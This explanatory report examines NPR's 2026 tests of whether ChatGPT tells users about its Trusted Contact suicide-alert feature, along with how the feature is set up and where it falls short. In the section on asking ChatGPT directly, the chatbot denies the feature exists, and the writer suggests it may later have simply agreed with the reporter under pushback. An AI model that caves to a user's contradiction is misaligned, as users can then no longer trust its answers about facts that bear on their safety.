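# NPR's September 2026 search for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, and what it found

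## What Trusted Contact is and why NPR went looking for it

Trusted Contact is an optional setting in ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI, that lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. In September 2026 Rhitu Chatterjee, a health correspondent for the US public radio network NPR, looked for it and found that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they checked with. ChatGPT didn't mention it to a colleague who opened a new account either, and when she asked about it directly, ChatGPT first replied that it saw no such feature. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) appeared on 14 September. Chatterjee's *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (2026) is the same article, as published by KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster.

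Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. In the United Kingdom, Samaritans runs a similar line.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user choose another adult in ChatGPT's settings to be alerted if the user may be at risk of self-harm. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature is active only once they do. If OpenAI's automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained reviewers look at the case. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short alert asking them to check in. The alert gives the general reason but no text from the chat. The feature is opt-in, so OpenAI has nobody to alert if the user hasn't set up a contact.

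ChatGPT still points such a user to helplines, and OpenAI presents Trusted Contact as an addition to those and to professional care. The reasoning is that social connection is one of the more important protections against suicide, and that a friend or relative can offer a kind of connection that a helpline can't.

### From a proposal to a launch

OpenAI described the idea more than eight months before the feature's release, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post of 26 August 2025. The post outlined two versions. The milder one would let users message or call saved contacts with one click, with suggested wording to make starting the conversation less daunting. The stronger one, which OpenAI was only "considering", would let people opt in to having ChatGPT reach a designated contact for them in severe cases. Trusted Contact is mostly the stronger version, though it keeps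 the suggested wording from the milder one.

In that post, OpenAI said it already passed conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be planning to harm other people, and the reviewers could refer an imminent threat to the police. It made no such referrals when users were a danger to themselves, citing privacy. ChatGPT could recommend a helpline to a suicidal user, but it was up to the user whether to tell anyone else. A trusted contact looks like a compromise between calling the authorities and telling no one, because another person learns of the risk and the user has agreed to this in advance.

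On the day OpenAI published the post, the family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). More suits followed, and a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them at the end of January 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI maintains, or a product, which would expose the company to strict liability for defects. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a filing in which OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.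 Separately, Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October, chiefly over what they call unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The dates are consistent with Trusted Contact being a product of this litigation, but they don't prove it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had meant to wait for its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to publish sooner.

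A week after the post, OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists trusted contacts among the areas of work, along with a promise of "a focused effort" to launch as many of the improvements as possible that year. OpenAI covered teenagers first, introducing parental controls in September 2025 that can alert a parent with a linked teen account when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced on 27 February 2026 that a version for adults would come "soon", and the rollout began on 7 May.

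OpenAI describes the adult feature as an extension of its alerts to parents, which may be technically fair, but it relies on a different person to turn it on. A worried parent has a reason to look for the controls. An adult's account has no second party, so only the user who might one day be at risk can turn on Trusted Contact. In March 2026, two months before the launch, the technology news site Futurism pointed out that users would have to know that a chatbot might pose some risk to their mental health and also want a loved one to hear about it. OpenAI did not then warn new users that heavy use could affect their mental health, Futurism noted, which makes it hard to see how they were supposed to know about the risk.

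### How many people it might concern

The usual figure for the scale of the problem comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week around 0.15% of active users, or about one in 670, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". In February 2026 it put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. Multiplying the two gives

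0.0015 × 900,000,000 = 1,350,000 people a week.

Chatterjee did this calculation in NPR's August 2026 article *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, and in September she rounded the result to "more than a million". The rate and the user count are four months apart, so the calculation assumes that the rate held steady while the number of users changed. Every 100 million users added or removed changes the result by 150,000, so "more than a million" would still be true if the user count were off by a good deal, but not if the rate were far off.

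The rate deserves more suspicion. OpenAI called it an initial analysis and warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour changed. These conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement greatly affect the total. False positives are part of the problem, and OpenAI explains them by comparison with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that catches every real case and wrongly flags just 1% of healthy people would, among 10,000 people, find the one who is ill and flag about 100 who aren't. Suicidal planning on ChatGPT is 15 times as common as this disease, if the estimate is right, which makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases, and it did not publish how many the 0.15% includes.

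The estimate also misses some people. It counts users with explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may well leave out somebody who only hints at suicide, or who writes about wanting to be dead without mentioning a plan. OpenAI also gave a figure with a wider definition, 0.05% of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but one can't turn that into a number of people without knowing how many such messages each person writes. Chatterjee's September wording, that more than a million users a week "discuss suicide and self-harm", is looser than the definition behind it. The number who discuss those subjects in any way, including students, novelists and worried friends, is presumably higher.

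A weekly figure also doesn't show how many different people there were over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.35 million, if the same people came back every week, to about 70 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI has published nothing that would narrow the range.

The 1.35 million figure is only a rough guide to the need for Trusted Contact. It doesn't separate adults, who can use the feature, from teenagers, who can't. It also isn't a forecast of alerts, because an alert depends on reviewers finding a serious safety concern, which is a different test from the one OpenAI used for its estimate. OpenAI's launch post describes serious safety situations as rare. They are rare as a share of users, but ChatGPT has so many users that a rare event can involve more people than live in most cities.

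A newer estimate of the share of users at risk would help. The February 2026 update did not include one, though it did update the number of users. In September 2026, NPR was still relying on the estimate OpenAI had released in October 2025.

### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR came to the subject through one death. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. In the autumn of 2024 she was between jobs, anxious and sleeping badly, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, who helped her find a therapist and doctors. She died by suicide in early February 2025. (In the September article Chatterjee puts the death in 2024; her much fuller August article has the 2025 date, and so does her radio report.)

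Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, said that neither Rottenberg's parents nor her closest friend had known how bad things were, and that her therapist had no idea she was suicidal. Months afterwards, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found a long record of conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used it for recipes, cover letters and puppy names. She had also used a prompt someone had shared on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry, and had told Harry about her suicidal thoughts. Reiley gave NPR the whole log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages.

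One exchange in the log bears directly on Trusted Contact. When Rottenberg disclosed the thoughts, ChatGPT listed steps that included seeking professional support, calling 988, and writing down the phone numbers of trusted friends or family members. So ChatGPT already advised having a contact, but it left acting on that advice entirely to Rottenberg, who was by then very unwell. NPR quotes Reiley's view that her daughter found the chatbot's advice "ignorable", probably because there were so many bullet points.

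In the radio version of the story, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (2026), Chatterjee told listeners that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. Reiley and her husband decided against a lawsuit. But she thinks that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and her daughter "might be alive today". The chat log cannot prove or disprove this, but it does show that Rottenberg told ChatGPT something that, by her mother's account, the people around her did not know.

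Trusted Contact is an attempt to deal with that kind of silence. It came 15 months too late for Rottenberg, and no one knows whether she would have used it. The feature would find it hard to help someone who is hiding her state of mind from everyone she loves, because she must first choose one of them and send an invitation.

### "Good adoption"

Chatterjee described the new feature in both the radio report and the August article, and she asked OpenAI how it was going. On air, the host, Scott Detrow, asked her whether it was helping people at risk. "We don't know yet," she answered. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, had told NPR that the company was seeing "good adoption", but OpenAI shared no data on how many people had opted in or how often the feature was used. In September Chatterjee reported the same phrase, again without numbers.

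"Good adoption" is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. It could refer to users who opened the setting, users who sent an invitation, or contacts who accepted one, and the feature is active only for the last group. Even a large, precise total might reveal little about the users most at risk. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users had an active contact. That would be nine million people, which most companies would call good adoption of an optional setting. If those nine million were as likely as other users to be at risk, they would include 13,500 of the 1.35 million who show explicit signs of risk in a given week, and OpenAI would have nobody to alert for the other 1,336,500.

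The real proportions could be better than this if people who have been through a crisis before are the most eager to sign up, or worse if people who hide suicidal thoughts are the least eager. Outsiders can't tell which without figures from the company.

### NPR's question

Even without adoption figures, a reporter can check whether users hear about Trusted Contact at all. For the September article, Chatterjee wanted to see how ChatGPT tells people about the feature, so that they can sign up "right away, before any crisis". She compared the feature to listing an emergency contact at a doctor's office.

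The comparison sets a high standard, because a receptionist gives the emergency contact form to every new patient. Patients don't need to know about the form or ask for it, and nobody takes the request as a comment on their health. An opt-in setting can work in much the same way if it appears during onboarding, the screens a new user sees when creating an account. Otherwise, it serves only people who have read about it elsewhere or happen to come across it.

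Users also need to hear about Trusted Contact before a crisis, because a contact has up to a week to accept the invitation and OpenAI can't send alerts until they do. If a user first learns of the feature during a crisis, it may not be active in time to help. OpenAI seems to understand this. Its launch post includes an endorsement from Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, who recommends helping people identify a trusted person "in advance". Chatterjee set out to learn whether ChatGPT was telling anyone about the feature.

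## How NPR searched, step by step

Chatterjee started with people who already used ChatGPT. NPR reported that ChatGPT had never alerted her to Trusted Contact, and that it hadn't alerted her editor or several other users they checked with. The feature had been available for four months when the article came out.

A few people's recollections can't show very much, though. NPR doesn't say how many users it asked or how it chose them. Suppose there were seven people in all, counting Chatterjee and her editor, and suppose they were a random sample of users. If OpenAI had told 35% of users about the feature, the chance that none of the seven had been among them would be

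0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in 20. Seven blanks would therefore be good evidence that OpenAI hadn't told most of its users. They would be poor evidence that it hadn't told a fifth of them, because then seven blanks would turn up about 21% of the time. And the real sample was presumably made up of people the journalists knew.

Another problem is that users may not remember a notice, since people dismiss notices on their phones without reading them. The type of account could also matter. OpenAI offers the feature only on personal accounts, not in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, according to its main help page for the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. If any of the users NPR asked had ChatGPT only through an employer, ChatGPT would have had no reason to tell them about a feature they couldn't use. NPR doesn't mention what kind of accounts they had.

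### A new account

Chatterjee then wondered whether ChatGPT tells new users about Trusted Contact. Megan Lim, a producer on NPR's news programme *All Things Considered*, had never used the chatbot and volunteered to find out. She opened the app on her phone, saw a welcome message and created an account when prompted. Nothing in the onboarding mentioned the feature. The app asked her to choose a voice, and she picked a soothing female one. The bot then greeted her in a British accent and asked what she would like to chat about.

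Lim's test involved only one person, but it is better evidence than the first step. She was looking for the feature as the screens went by, so she didn't have to rely on memory. Most new users of the same app in the same country probably see much the same screens, so one careful run can reveal a good deal about what the others see. But companies often try different screens on different groups, and signing up on a computer may differ from signing up on a phone. NPR also doesn't give the date of Lim's test, which makes it harder to compare with later versions of the app.

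Lim's first few minutes can't rule out a prompt that appears later, perhaps after a week of use. But Chatterjee and the other existing users had used ChatGPT long enough to see such a prompt, and none of them reported one, so the two steps together are more convincing than either alone.

### Asking ChatGPT directly

When ChatGPT still hadn't brought up the feature, Lim asked whether it had a Trusted Contact feature for people with mental health issues, and under what circumstances it offered it. The bot replied that it wasn't seeing "a general Trusted Contact feature for that scenario" and suggested she might be thinking of another app.

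Chatterjee stepped in to say that they meant OpenAI's ChatGPT. The bot told her she was right. It said it did have the feature, for serious safety concerns and not for general stress, and that users could sign up in the app's settings. Chatterjee asked what would happen if a user didn't know about it. "If they haven't set it up, then nothing happens," the bot answered. It explained that ChatGPT can't notify anyone on behalf of a person at serious risk who hasn't set up the feature, but that it could still respond supportively, including by urging the person to reach out to a loved one or contact 988.

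The way Lim asked may partly explain the bot's first reply, but it doesn't excuse the suggestion about another app. Trusted Contact is not a general feature for people with mental health issues, so the bot was arguably right to reject her description. Lim was also speaking, so the bot had no capital letters to go by and may have taken "trusted contact" as a description of some feature rather than its name. Still, someone who understood the feature and objected only to Lim's wording would have told her what it was for.

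The bot's later answers were mostly accurate and consistent with OpenAI's help page. But in the answers NPR reports, it left out that the contact has to accept the invitation before the feature is active, so a listener could easily have concluded that entering a friend's details was enough.

The bot also never answered the second half of Lim's question, about when ChatGPT offers the feature. Chatterjee's follow-up gave it another chance, since a user who doesn't know about Trusted Contact needs to be offered it. The bot correctly described what happens when a user hasn't set up a contact, but didn't explain how that user would learn to set one up. OpenAI said by email that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts.

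The journalists got past the wrong answer because NPR had reported on Trusted Contact in August, so Chatterjee could confidently contradict the bot. Someone who had half-heard about the feature from a friend would have had much less reason to argue. For that person, a false denial is worse than no answer because it gives them a reason to stop looking.

### Why a chatbot can be wrong about its own product

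ChatGPT can lack information about one of its own features because the language model that produces its answers doesn't automatically have access to the app around it and can't open the settings menu. The model has only what it learned in training and whatever OpenAI's software passes to it during the conversation.

A model's training data ends at a particular date, known as the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, a reference page for software developers, gives a cutoff of 31 July 2025 for the company's main model for spoken conversation. OpenAI first floated the idea of Trusted Contact in a post 26 days after that date, and launched the feature more than nine months after the cutoff. If Lim was talking to this model, its training data couldn't have included anything OpenAI had published about the feature.

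NPR doesn't name the model, so this is an inference. Lim had just created her account and was probably using the free version of ChatGPT. Free users now get GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live FAQ*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe Quip as a mini version and date it to 15 October, after NPR's search, so Lim may well have had an earlier mini model, whose cutoff could be different.

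A model with an old cutoff can still give up-to-date answers if it receives newer information during the conversation. OpenAI can include a few sentences about Trusted Contact in the instructions the model gets at the start of each conversation, or a search can supply the information. GPT-Live 1 can listen and speak while a second system in the background handles questions that need reasoning or outside tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* listed versions of GPT-5.5 as the background models, and on 9 September 2026 OpenAI added GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as options for searches and harder questions.

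A voice assistant's search tool only helps if something triggers a search. OpenAI suggests that developers test a voice assistant by asking a question that needs current information, then checking that the spoken answer reflects the search result. Lim's question also needed current information, but it didn't sound that way. A question about yesterday's football scores obviously calls for a search, but a question about what an app can do might seem like one the app's own model should already be able to answer. A model with no information about a feature can also give the same "no" as one with good evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

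After Chatterjee corrected the bot, its second answer correctly mentioned settings and "serious safety concerns." Her correction, as NPR quotes it, included neither detail and said only that she meant OpenAI's ChatGPT. The bot could have guessed that an app feature would be in the settings, but "serious safety concerns" is very close to OpenAI's own wording. This makes it more likely that the bot had found some information about the feature, though it may have simply agreed with her, as chatbots often do when a user contradicts them.

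The reply to Chatterjee's next question began with "Hang on", which may be another small clue that ChatGPT was searching. In its notes on the October voice update, OpenAI mentions a wider range of short phrases that ChatGPT uses to tell people it is searching. "Hang on" would fit, though it could just as easily be filler.

A simple control would help show whether ChatGPT had retrieved information about the feature or was just agreeing with Chatterjee. A tester could ask ChatGPT about an invented safety feature and, after it denied having one, insist that it does. If ChatGPT then changed its answer and described the invented feature, its agreement with Chatterjee would be much weaker evidence of retrieval. NPR doesn't report trying this and didn't particularly need to, since it wanted to know what ChatGPT tells users rather than how the model arrives at its answers.

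### OpenAI also tells users to ask ChatGPT

It was reasonable for Lim to ask the chatbot for product information, because by 23 August 2026 OpenAI's help page said that users could ask ChatGPT to check their trusted contact status or explain how to manage a contact in settings. In early June, OpenAI had given only the route through the settings menu.

Checking someone's status is harder than confirming that the feature exists. ChatGPT can't learn from its training data whether a particular user's friend recently accepted an invitation, so it would have to get that from the user's account when the user asks. If the advice works as written, OpenAI must have connected ChatGPT to information about Trusted Contact in at least some conversations, and the bot that answered Lim either lacked that connection or failed to use it.

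The most likely difference is that Lim was speaking. The August help page didn't mention ChatGPT voice at all, let alone warn users that the advice might not work there. Someone who followed OpenAI's instructions by asking the question aloud might still have been told that there was no such feature.

Even when the advice works, it can't do much to help people discover the feature. A person has to know about Trusted Contact to ask about their status, and anyone reading the advice is already on the feature's help page. The advice is more useful to people who have sent an invitation and can't remember whether their contact accepted.

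### ChatGPT voice

After the test, NPR told OpenAI what it had found. Gaby Raila, the spokesperson who had earlier reported "good adoption", replied by email that Trusted Contact wasn't available on ChatGPT voice and that the company was working on it.

This partly explains what happened to Lim. If the feature didn't work in voice, it is less surprising that the voice bot failed to mention or recognise it. But it doesn't explain why the feature wasn't mentioned during account creation, which took place on ordinary screens before any conversation began. It also doesn't explain what happened to the existing users, unless all of them only ever spoke to ChatGPT.

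"Not available" could mean several things, and the differences matter to users:

- ChatGPT doesn't suggest Trusted Contact during a spoken conversation.
- Users can't set up or manage a contact by voice.
- OpenAI's monitoring for alerts doesn't cover spoken conversations, so that a user with an active contact could talk about suicide aloud without any chance of the contact hearing about it.

The first two would be inconveniences, since the user could still go to the settings menu, but the third would be a gap in the protection that users would have no obvious way to notice. Raila then described what ChatGPT may do when somebody is typing, which suggests that she meant the first, but her words as NPR reports them would fit any of the three. OpenAI's August help page describes the automated monitoring without separating speech from text, so a user who had set up a contact could reasonably have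 assumed that the monitoring covered both.

Many people could be affected. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, it said that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features like Voice and Dictation, roughly a sixth of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February. The relevant number is smaller, because Dictation turns speech into a written message, and a dictated conversation is presumably the same as a typed one for safety purposes. Many voice users also type at other times. Still, OpenAI's examples of how people use spoken ChatGPT include just chatting during their commute, and such open-ended talk seems at least as likely to turn to someone's state of mind as a request for a spreadsheet formula.

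OpenAI has kept developing ChatGPT's voice feature since NPR's article. On 23 September it let voice users work with plugins and connected apps. It also added voice to ChatGPT Work, so people can create documents or use a browser by speaking. The October update added more natural accents and new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. OpenAI didn't mention Trusted Contact in either announcement, and its release notes up to 30 October don't record it being added to voice.

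OpenAI could have changed the safety system without announcing it. But these notes are detailed enough to include a Snake game that some users see while they wait for an image. If OpenAI had extended Trusted Contact to voice by the end of October, it would probably have told users, particularly after admitting the gap to a national broadcaster.

### Tests NPR did not report

NPR asked its direct questions in one spoken conversation, using a new account. Chatbots' answers to the same question vary, so another tester might have got a correct reply straight away. The conversation shows that ChatGPT can deny having the feature, but not how often it does.

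The obvious next test would have been to type the same question. A correct answer in text would have meant the problem was probably in voice mode, while the same mistake would have shown a much wider problem and made OpenAI's explanation much less satisfying. Asking 20 times in each mode, with a fresh conversation each time, would have taken an afternoon and given a rough error rate for both. NPR could also have usefully asked in plainer words, such as whether ChatGPT can contact a friend if the user is in trouble, because people who haven't heard of Trusted Contact won't use its name.

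A more serious gap is that NPR reports no test in which someone typed about suicide, the one situation in which OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest the feature. Reporters have good reasons to be wary of staging such a conversation, and distress is difficult to imitate convincingly. But without such a test, readers have only the company's word that ChatGPT makes the suggestion, and they don't know how often it does.

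NPR doesn't describe its reporters completing the set-up either. The only person in the article who goes through the steps is Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist Chatterjee interviewed. The journalists' search tested whether ChatGPT would tell them about the feature. Discoverability also depends on whether a user who has heard of Trusted Contact can find it without directions.

KPBS and another public radio station, WAMC, ran Chatterjee's article under a headline with the phrase "hard to find". The headline on the website of New York's WNYC instead included the question "where can you find it?" WNYC's wording fits the reported search better, whether or not the feature is hard to find. ChatGPT told Chatterjee that the feature was in the settings, and her account doesn't mention anyone at NPR opening the settings to look.

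## Where the setting is and how to complete it

Users can reach Trusted Contact by opening ChatGPT's Settings and choosing "Trusted contact". OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* gives this path without separate directions for computers and phones. OpenAI's main help page for the feature gave the same path in early June and late August 2026, and OpenAI's release notes through 30 October don't mention any change to it.

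*ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, from the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, is more helpful for someone who can't find Settings. On a computer, the user clicks their profile name in the bottom-left corner, selects Settings and looks for the feature in the menu. On a phone, they tap their profile name, scroll to App Settings and select the feature. Tom's Guide wrote these directions when the feature was new, and its labels differ slightly from OpenAI's, but the route is the same.

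In May, some people could have followed the right path and not found the setting, because OpenAI was releasing the feature gradually "over the coming weeks". By autumn, a missing menu item more likely meant that the account wasn't eligible.

On 21 September, a week after NPR's article, OpenAI began adding a Privacy Center to ChatGPT. It links to the settings for chat privacy, memory, personalisation, data use, connected apps and account security. OpenAI doesn't list Trusted Contact among the topics, so the new page probably doesn't link to it.

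### Who can use it

Trusted Contact is for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts in most countries and territories. Accounts in shared workspaces don't qualify. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't list the excluded countries and territories or mention needing a paid subscription. It directs users too young for the feature to its parental controls.

The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. It is less clear whether users in South Korea must also be 19. OpenAI puts an asterisk beside the age limits for both users and contacts, but the footnote mentions only contacts.

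Each eligible account can have one contact. Since 30 October, OpenAI has let people stay signed in to two accounts on their phones and switch between them. Each account keeps its own settings, so someone with two personal accounts would presumably have to set up a contact in both. Someone who switches between a personal account and an employer's workspace can have a contact only in the personal one.

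People who use ChatGPT without an account cannot name a trusted contact. People can use ChatGPT without signing in, and since July those in the European Economic Area have also been able to message it on WhatsApp without an account.

### Filling in the form

The user needs the other person's full name and email address, and should check that they are old enough. The steps are:

1. Open Settings and select "Trusted contact".
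2. Select "Add contact".
3. Enter the person's name and email address, and preferably a phone number.
4. Tick the consent box.
5. Select "Save changes".

The email address is required, so a grandparent who has a phone but no email can't be a contact. The phone number is optional, but OpenAI recommends including it. With a number, OpenAI can send the invitation and any later alert by text message or WhatsApp as well as email, which is useful because an email can easily sit in a spam folder for a week.

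"Save changes" is an unfortunate name for the last button because settings in most apps take effect once they are saved, while here saving only sends an invitation. OpenAI's launch post showed a final screen confirming that the invitation had been sent, which should help, but a user in a hurry could still close the app thinking that setup was complete.

### Waiting for the other person

The feature becomes active only if the other person accepts the invitation, which expires after a week. It arrives by email, text message or WhatsApp, or inside ChatGPT if they use it, and sometimes by several of these at once. To accept, they open the invitation, read an explanation of the role and select "Accept". They don't need a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*.

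Suppose a woman reads NPR's article on Monday 14 September 2026 and that evening invites her brother to be her trusted contact. He sees the email but forgets to accept, and the invitation expires on Monday 21 September. OpenAI couldn't have alerted him during that week, whatever she typed to ChatGPT, because he hadn't accepted.

OpenAI then tells her that her brother couldn't be confirmed and that she can choose somebody else. If she invites a friend that day and the friend also takes the full week to accept, the feature becomes active on 28 September, two weeks after she first completed the form. If she had phoned her brother on the first evening and he had accepted during the call, it would have been active that evening.

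Anyone who needs help during the wait should contact 988 or a local helpline. This also applies once the feature is active, because OpenAI warns users not to rely on it alone for their safety.

### Whom to choose, and why to ask first

OpenAI recommends choosing a family member or close friend whom the user knows well and has an ongoing relationship with. It should be someone the user can be honest with and usually reach, and who could check in or help the user find more support.

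One person may not have all these qualities. A sister who answers every message within minutes may be the last person someone wants to tell about suicidal thoughts, while an old friend who would understand may live nine time zones away. Because the user can name only one contact, being easy to reach probably matters more than it would in choosing a confidant. An alert is of little use if the contact reads it two days later. But a quick reply could do harm if it is angry or blaming.

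OpenAI also advises talking to the person before adding them, so that both know what to expect and what kind of support would help. It suggests wording that it says draws on outside expert advice. In one example, the user says they find it difficult to ask for help directly and asks whether the friend would be comfortable in the role. In another, the user tells the friend that a phone call would be the best way to check in. OpenAI suggests finding a private moment and says the user doesn't have to explain everything at once.

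Talking beforehand is useful partly because an alert contains so little information. If the user and the contact have already agreed that the contact will phone, and whom else to call if nobody answers, the contact will know what to do.

An unexpected message that names a friend, brings up suicide and asks the recipient to follow a link could also easily look like a scam, so the recipient may ignore it or, worse, decline it. A warning from the friend beforehand makes both less likely.

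The form doesn't require users to talk to their friend before sending the invitation, and some will skip that awkward conversation because it is the hardest part. The invitation can explain the role instead, but a surprised friend then has to decide alone within one week.

### What the invitation reveals

The invitation includes the user's name and email address so that the recipient can get in touch. OpenAI says on its page for contacts that the invitation may include a phone number instead of the email address. The recipient learns which details the user has given OpenAI, and an old or rarely used email address may make the invitation look more like a scam.

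The recipient also learns that the user has a ChatGPT account and has thought about the possibility of a crisis. Anyone eligible can send an invitation at any time, so it isn't a sign that the user is in danger, but a worried friend may well read it as one. A short conversation can clear this up too.

### What OpenAI keeps about the contact

The user gives OpenAI another person's name, email address and perhaps phone number before that person has agreed to anything. OpenAI may also record whether that person accepted or declined the invitation, whether it expired or the user withdrew it, and whether anyone later removed the contact.

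For contacts who don't otherwise use its services, OpenAI says it uses this information only to run the feature and keep it secure. It gives no fixed retention period, but says it keeps the information for as long as needed to manage the invitation or the relationship, and may keep some of it longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. It may share the information with affiliates and service providers, and with authorities where the law requires it or where OpenAI considers it necessary to protect rights, safety and security. It may also send the information outside the contact's country, including to the United States.

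Where the law requires a stated legal basis for handling personal data, OpenAI mostly relies on "legitimate interests", meaning it has a good enough reason of its own to use the data. The reason it gives is protecting people's lives and health. OpenAI would have difficulty relying on the contact's consent at the start, because it needs the contact's address to ask for it. A contact can object by declining the invitation or, after accepting, by asking to leave the role.

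This seems a modest amount of data for the purpose. But people who avoid ChatGPT because they don't want OpenAI to have their details might object to a friend sharing them, and the user can only find that out by asking first.

### Declined and expired invitations

If someone declines an invitation to be a trusted contact, the same user can't add them again, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. The rule protects people from repeated requests, but it also applies to a friend who mistook the invitation for spam, or who was overwhelmed that week and would have agreed a month later. OpenAI doesn't describe any way to undo a refusal.

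The ban on further invitations applies to people who have "actively declined", so someone who let an invitation expire should be eligible for another. In both cases, though, OpenAI prompts the user to choose a different person.

OpenAI tries to spare everyone's feelings by telling the user only that the person can't be their contact "at this time", whether the person declined, missed the deadline or was too young. But if the user invites the same friend again and ChatGPT doesn't allow it, one of the likelier explanations is that the friend declined the first time, which OpenAI's main help page lists among the possible reasons. Someone who is already feeling low could take that badly.

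### Changing or removing a contact

Users can't correct one detail of their contact on its own, although OpenAI said at launch that they could always edit their contact in settings. They have to remove the contact, confirm the removal, enter the person's details again and save. OpenAI then sends a new invitation, and the contact has another week to accept it.

So a friend's new phone number can leave the user without an active contact for days. The friend also gets a notice that they have been removed, followed by a new request, and might think the user fell out with them and then made up. The change is best made while the friend is on the phone and can accept at once. Entering the phone number at the start also helps, because adding it later would presumably require the same process.

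A typo in the email address causes a similar problem. If nobody uses the mistyped address and the user hasn't given a phone number, the invitation may expire. If a stranger uses it, they receive the user's name and contact details and an invitation to a very personal role.

To remove a contact, a user selects "Remove" on the same settings screen and confirms. The contact then receives a brief notice. This is fair to a friend who might otherwise think they were still the trusted contact, but it also means a user can't remove someone without that person being told. Someone leaving a controlling partner, for instance, might have good reason to worry about the notice.

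A contact can decline the invitation with a link or a button. To leave after accepting, they must write to OpenAI's support team and give the email address or phone number that received the invitation. OpenAI says the removal can take up to a week. It doesn't say whether the contact could still receive an alert during that time, but this seems likely because the removal wouldn't yet have taken effect.

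### Only one contact

The limit of one contact makes all these gaps more serious, because there is no second person to cover them. It also matters when everything is working. Suppose a contact has a 70% chance of seeing an alert within an hour. If the user could name two people with the same chance, and whether one saw it had no bearing on whether the other did, the chance that at least one of them would see it within the hour would be

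1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its help pages why users can name only one contact. If there were two, each might assume that the other had already called, and one more person would learn something very private. Alerting a second contact only if the first didn't respond might avoid most of these problems, but OpenAI would need a way to know whether the first had responded.

### Finding out about it and getting through it

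Whiteside, the psychologist in NPR's article, tried setting up the feature. She found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset.

Both halves of Whiteside's judgement are plausible. The form has only three fields, and two of them are a name and an email address. But she is one person, and as a psychologist she is probably more at ease than most people with the subject of suicide. She also already knew the setting existed, so her trial is evidence about how hard it is to complete, but can't show how likely users are to learn about it.

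Her caution about upset users probably applies more to the decisions involved than to the typing. Someone in distress has to choose one person, believe that person would want to know, perhaps start a conversation they have been avoiding for months, and then wait. A better form wouldn't make these steps much easier.

Not knowing about the feature and not completing the form are separate problems that need different remedies. For example, if 1,000 adults would want a contact but only 50 learn of the feature, and 45 of those complete the form, making the form effortless would add at most five people. Telling all 1,000 about the feature would bring the total to 900 at the same completion rate. These numbers are invented, but NPR found no one whom ChatGPT had told about the feature, which suggests that more people miss out because they don't know about it than because they don't complete the form.

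The completion rate of nine in ten may not hold for everyone. If Whiteside is right, people who first hear of the feature when they are very upset will complete the form less often than people who hear of it on an ordinary day. If only two in ten completed it, telling all 1,000 people would produce 200 completed forms.

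## What ChatGPT does when a user raises suicide

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that when ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant emotional distress in what a user types, it "may" prompt them to set up Trusted Contact. The company hasn't said how often this happens.

Raila said only that ChatGPT "may" make the offer, which would be true at almost any rate. By a rough estimate, 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT made the offer to 1% of them, 13,500 people would hear about the feature each week. If it made the offer to 90%, 1,215,000 would.

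The threshold is just as unclear. In NPR's account, Raila describes two conditions joined by "and", so a person who mentions suicidal thoughts calmly might meet the first but not the second. It's also unclear what ChatGPT writes when it offers the feature. If it only says that the feature is in Settings, a distressed person has to leave the conversation to find it. A button that opened the form would be much easier for them.

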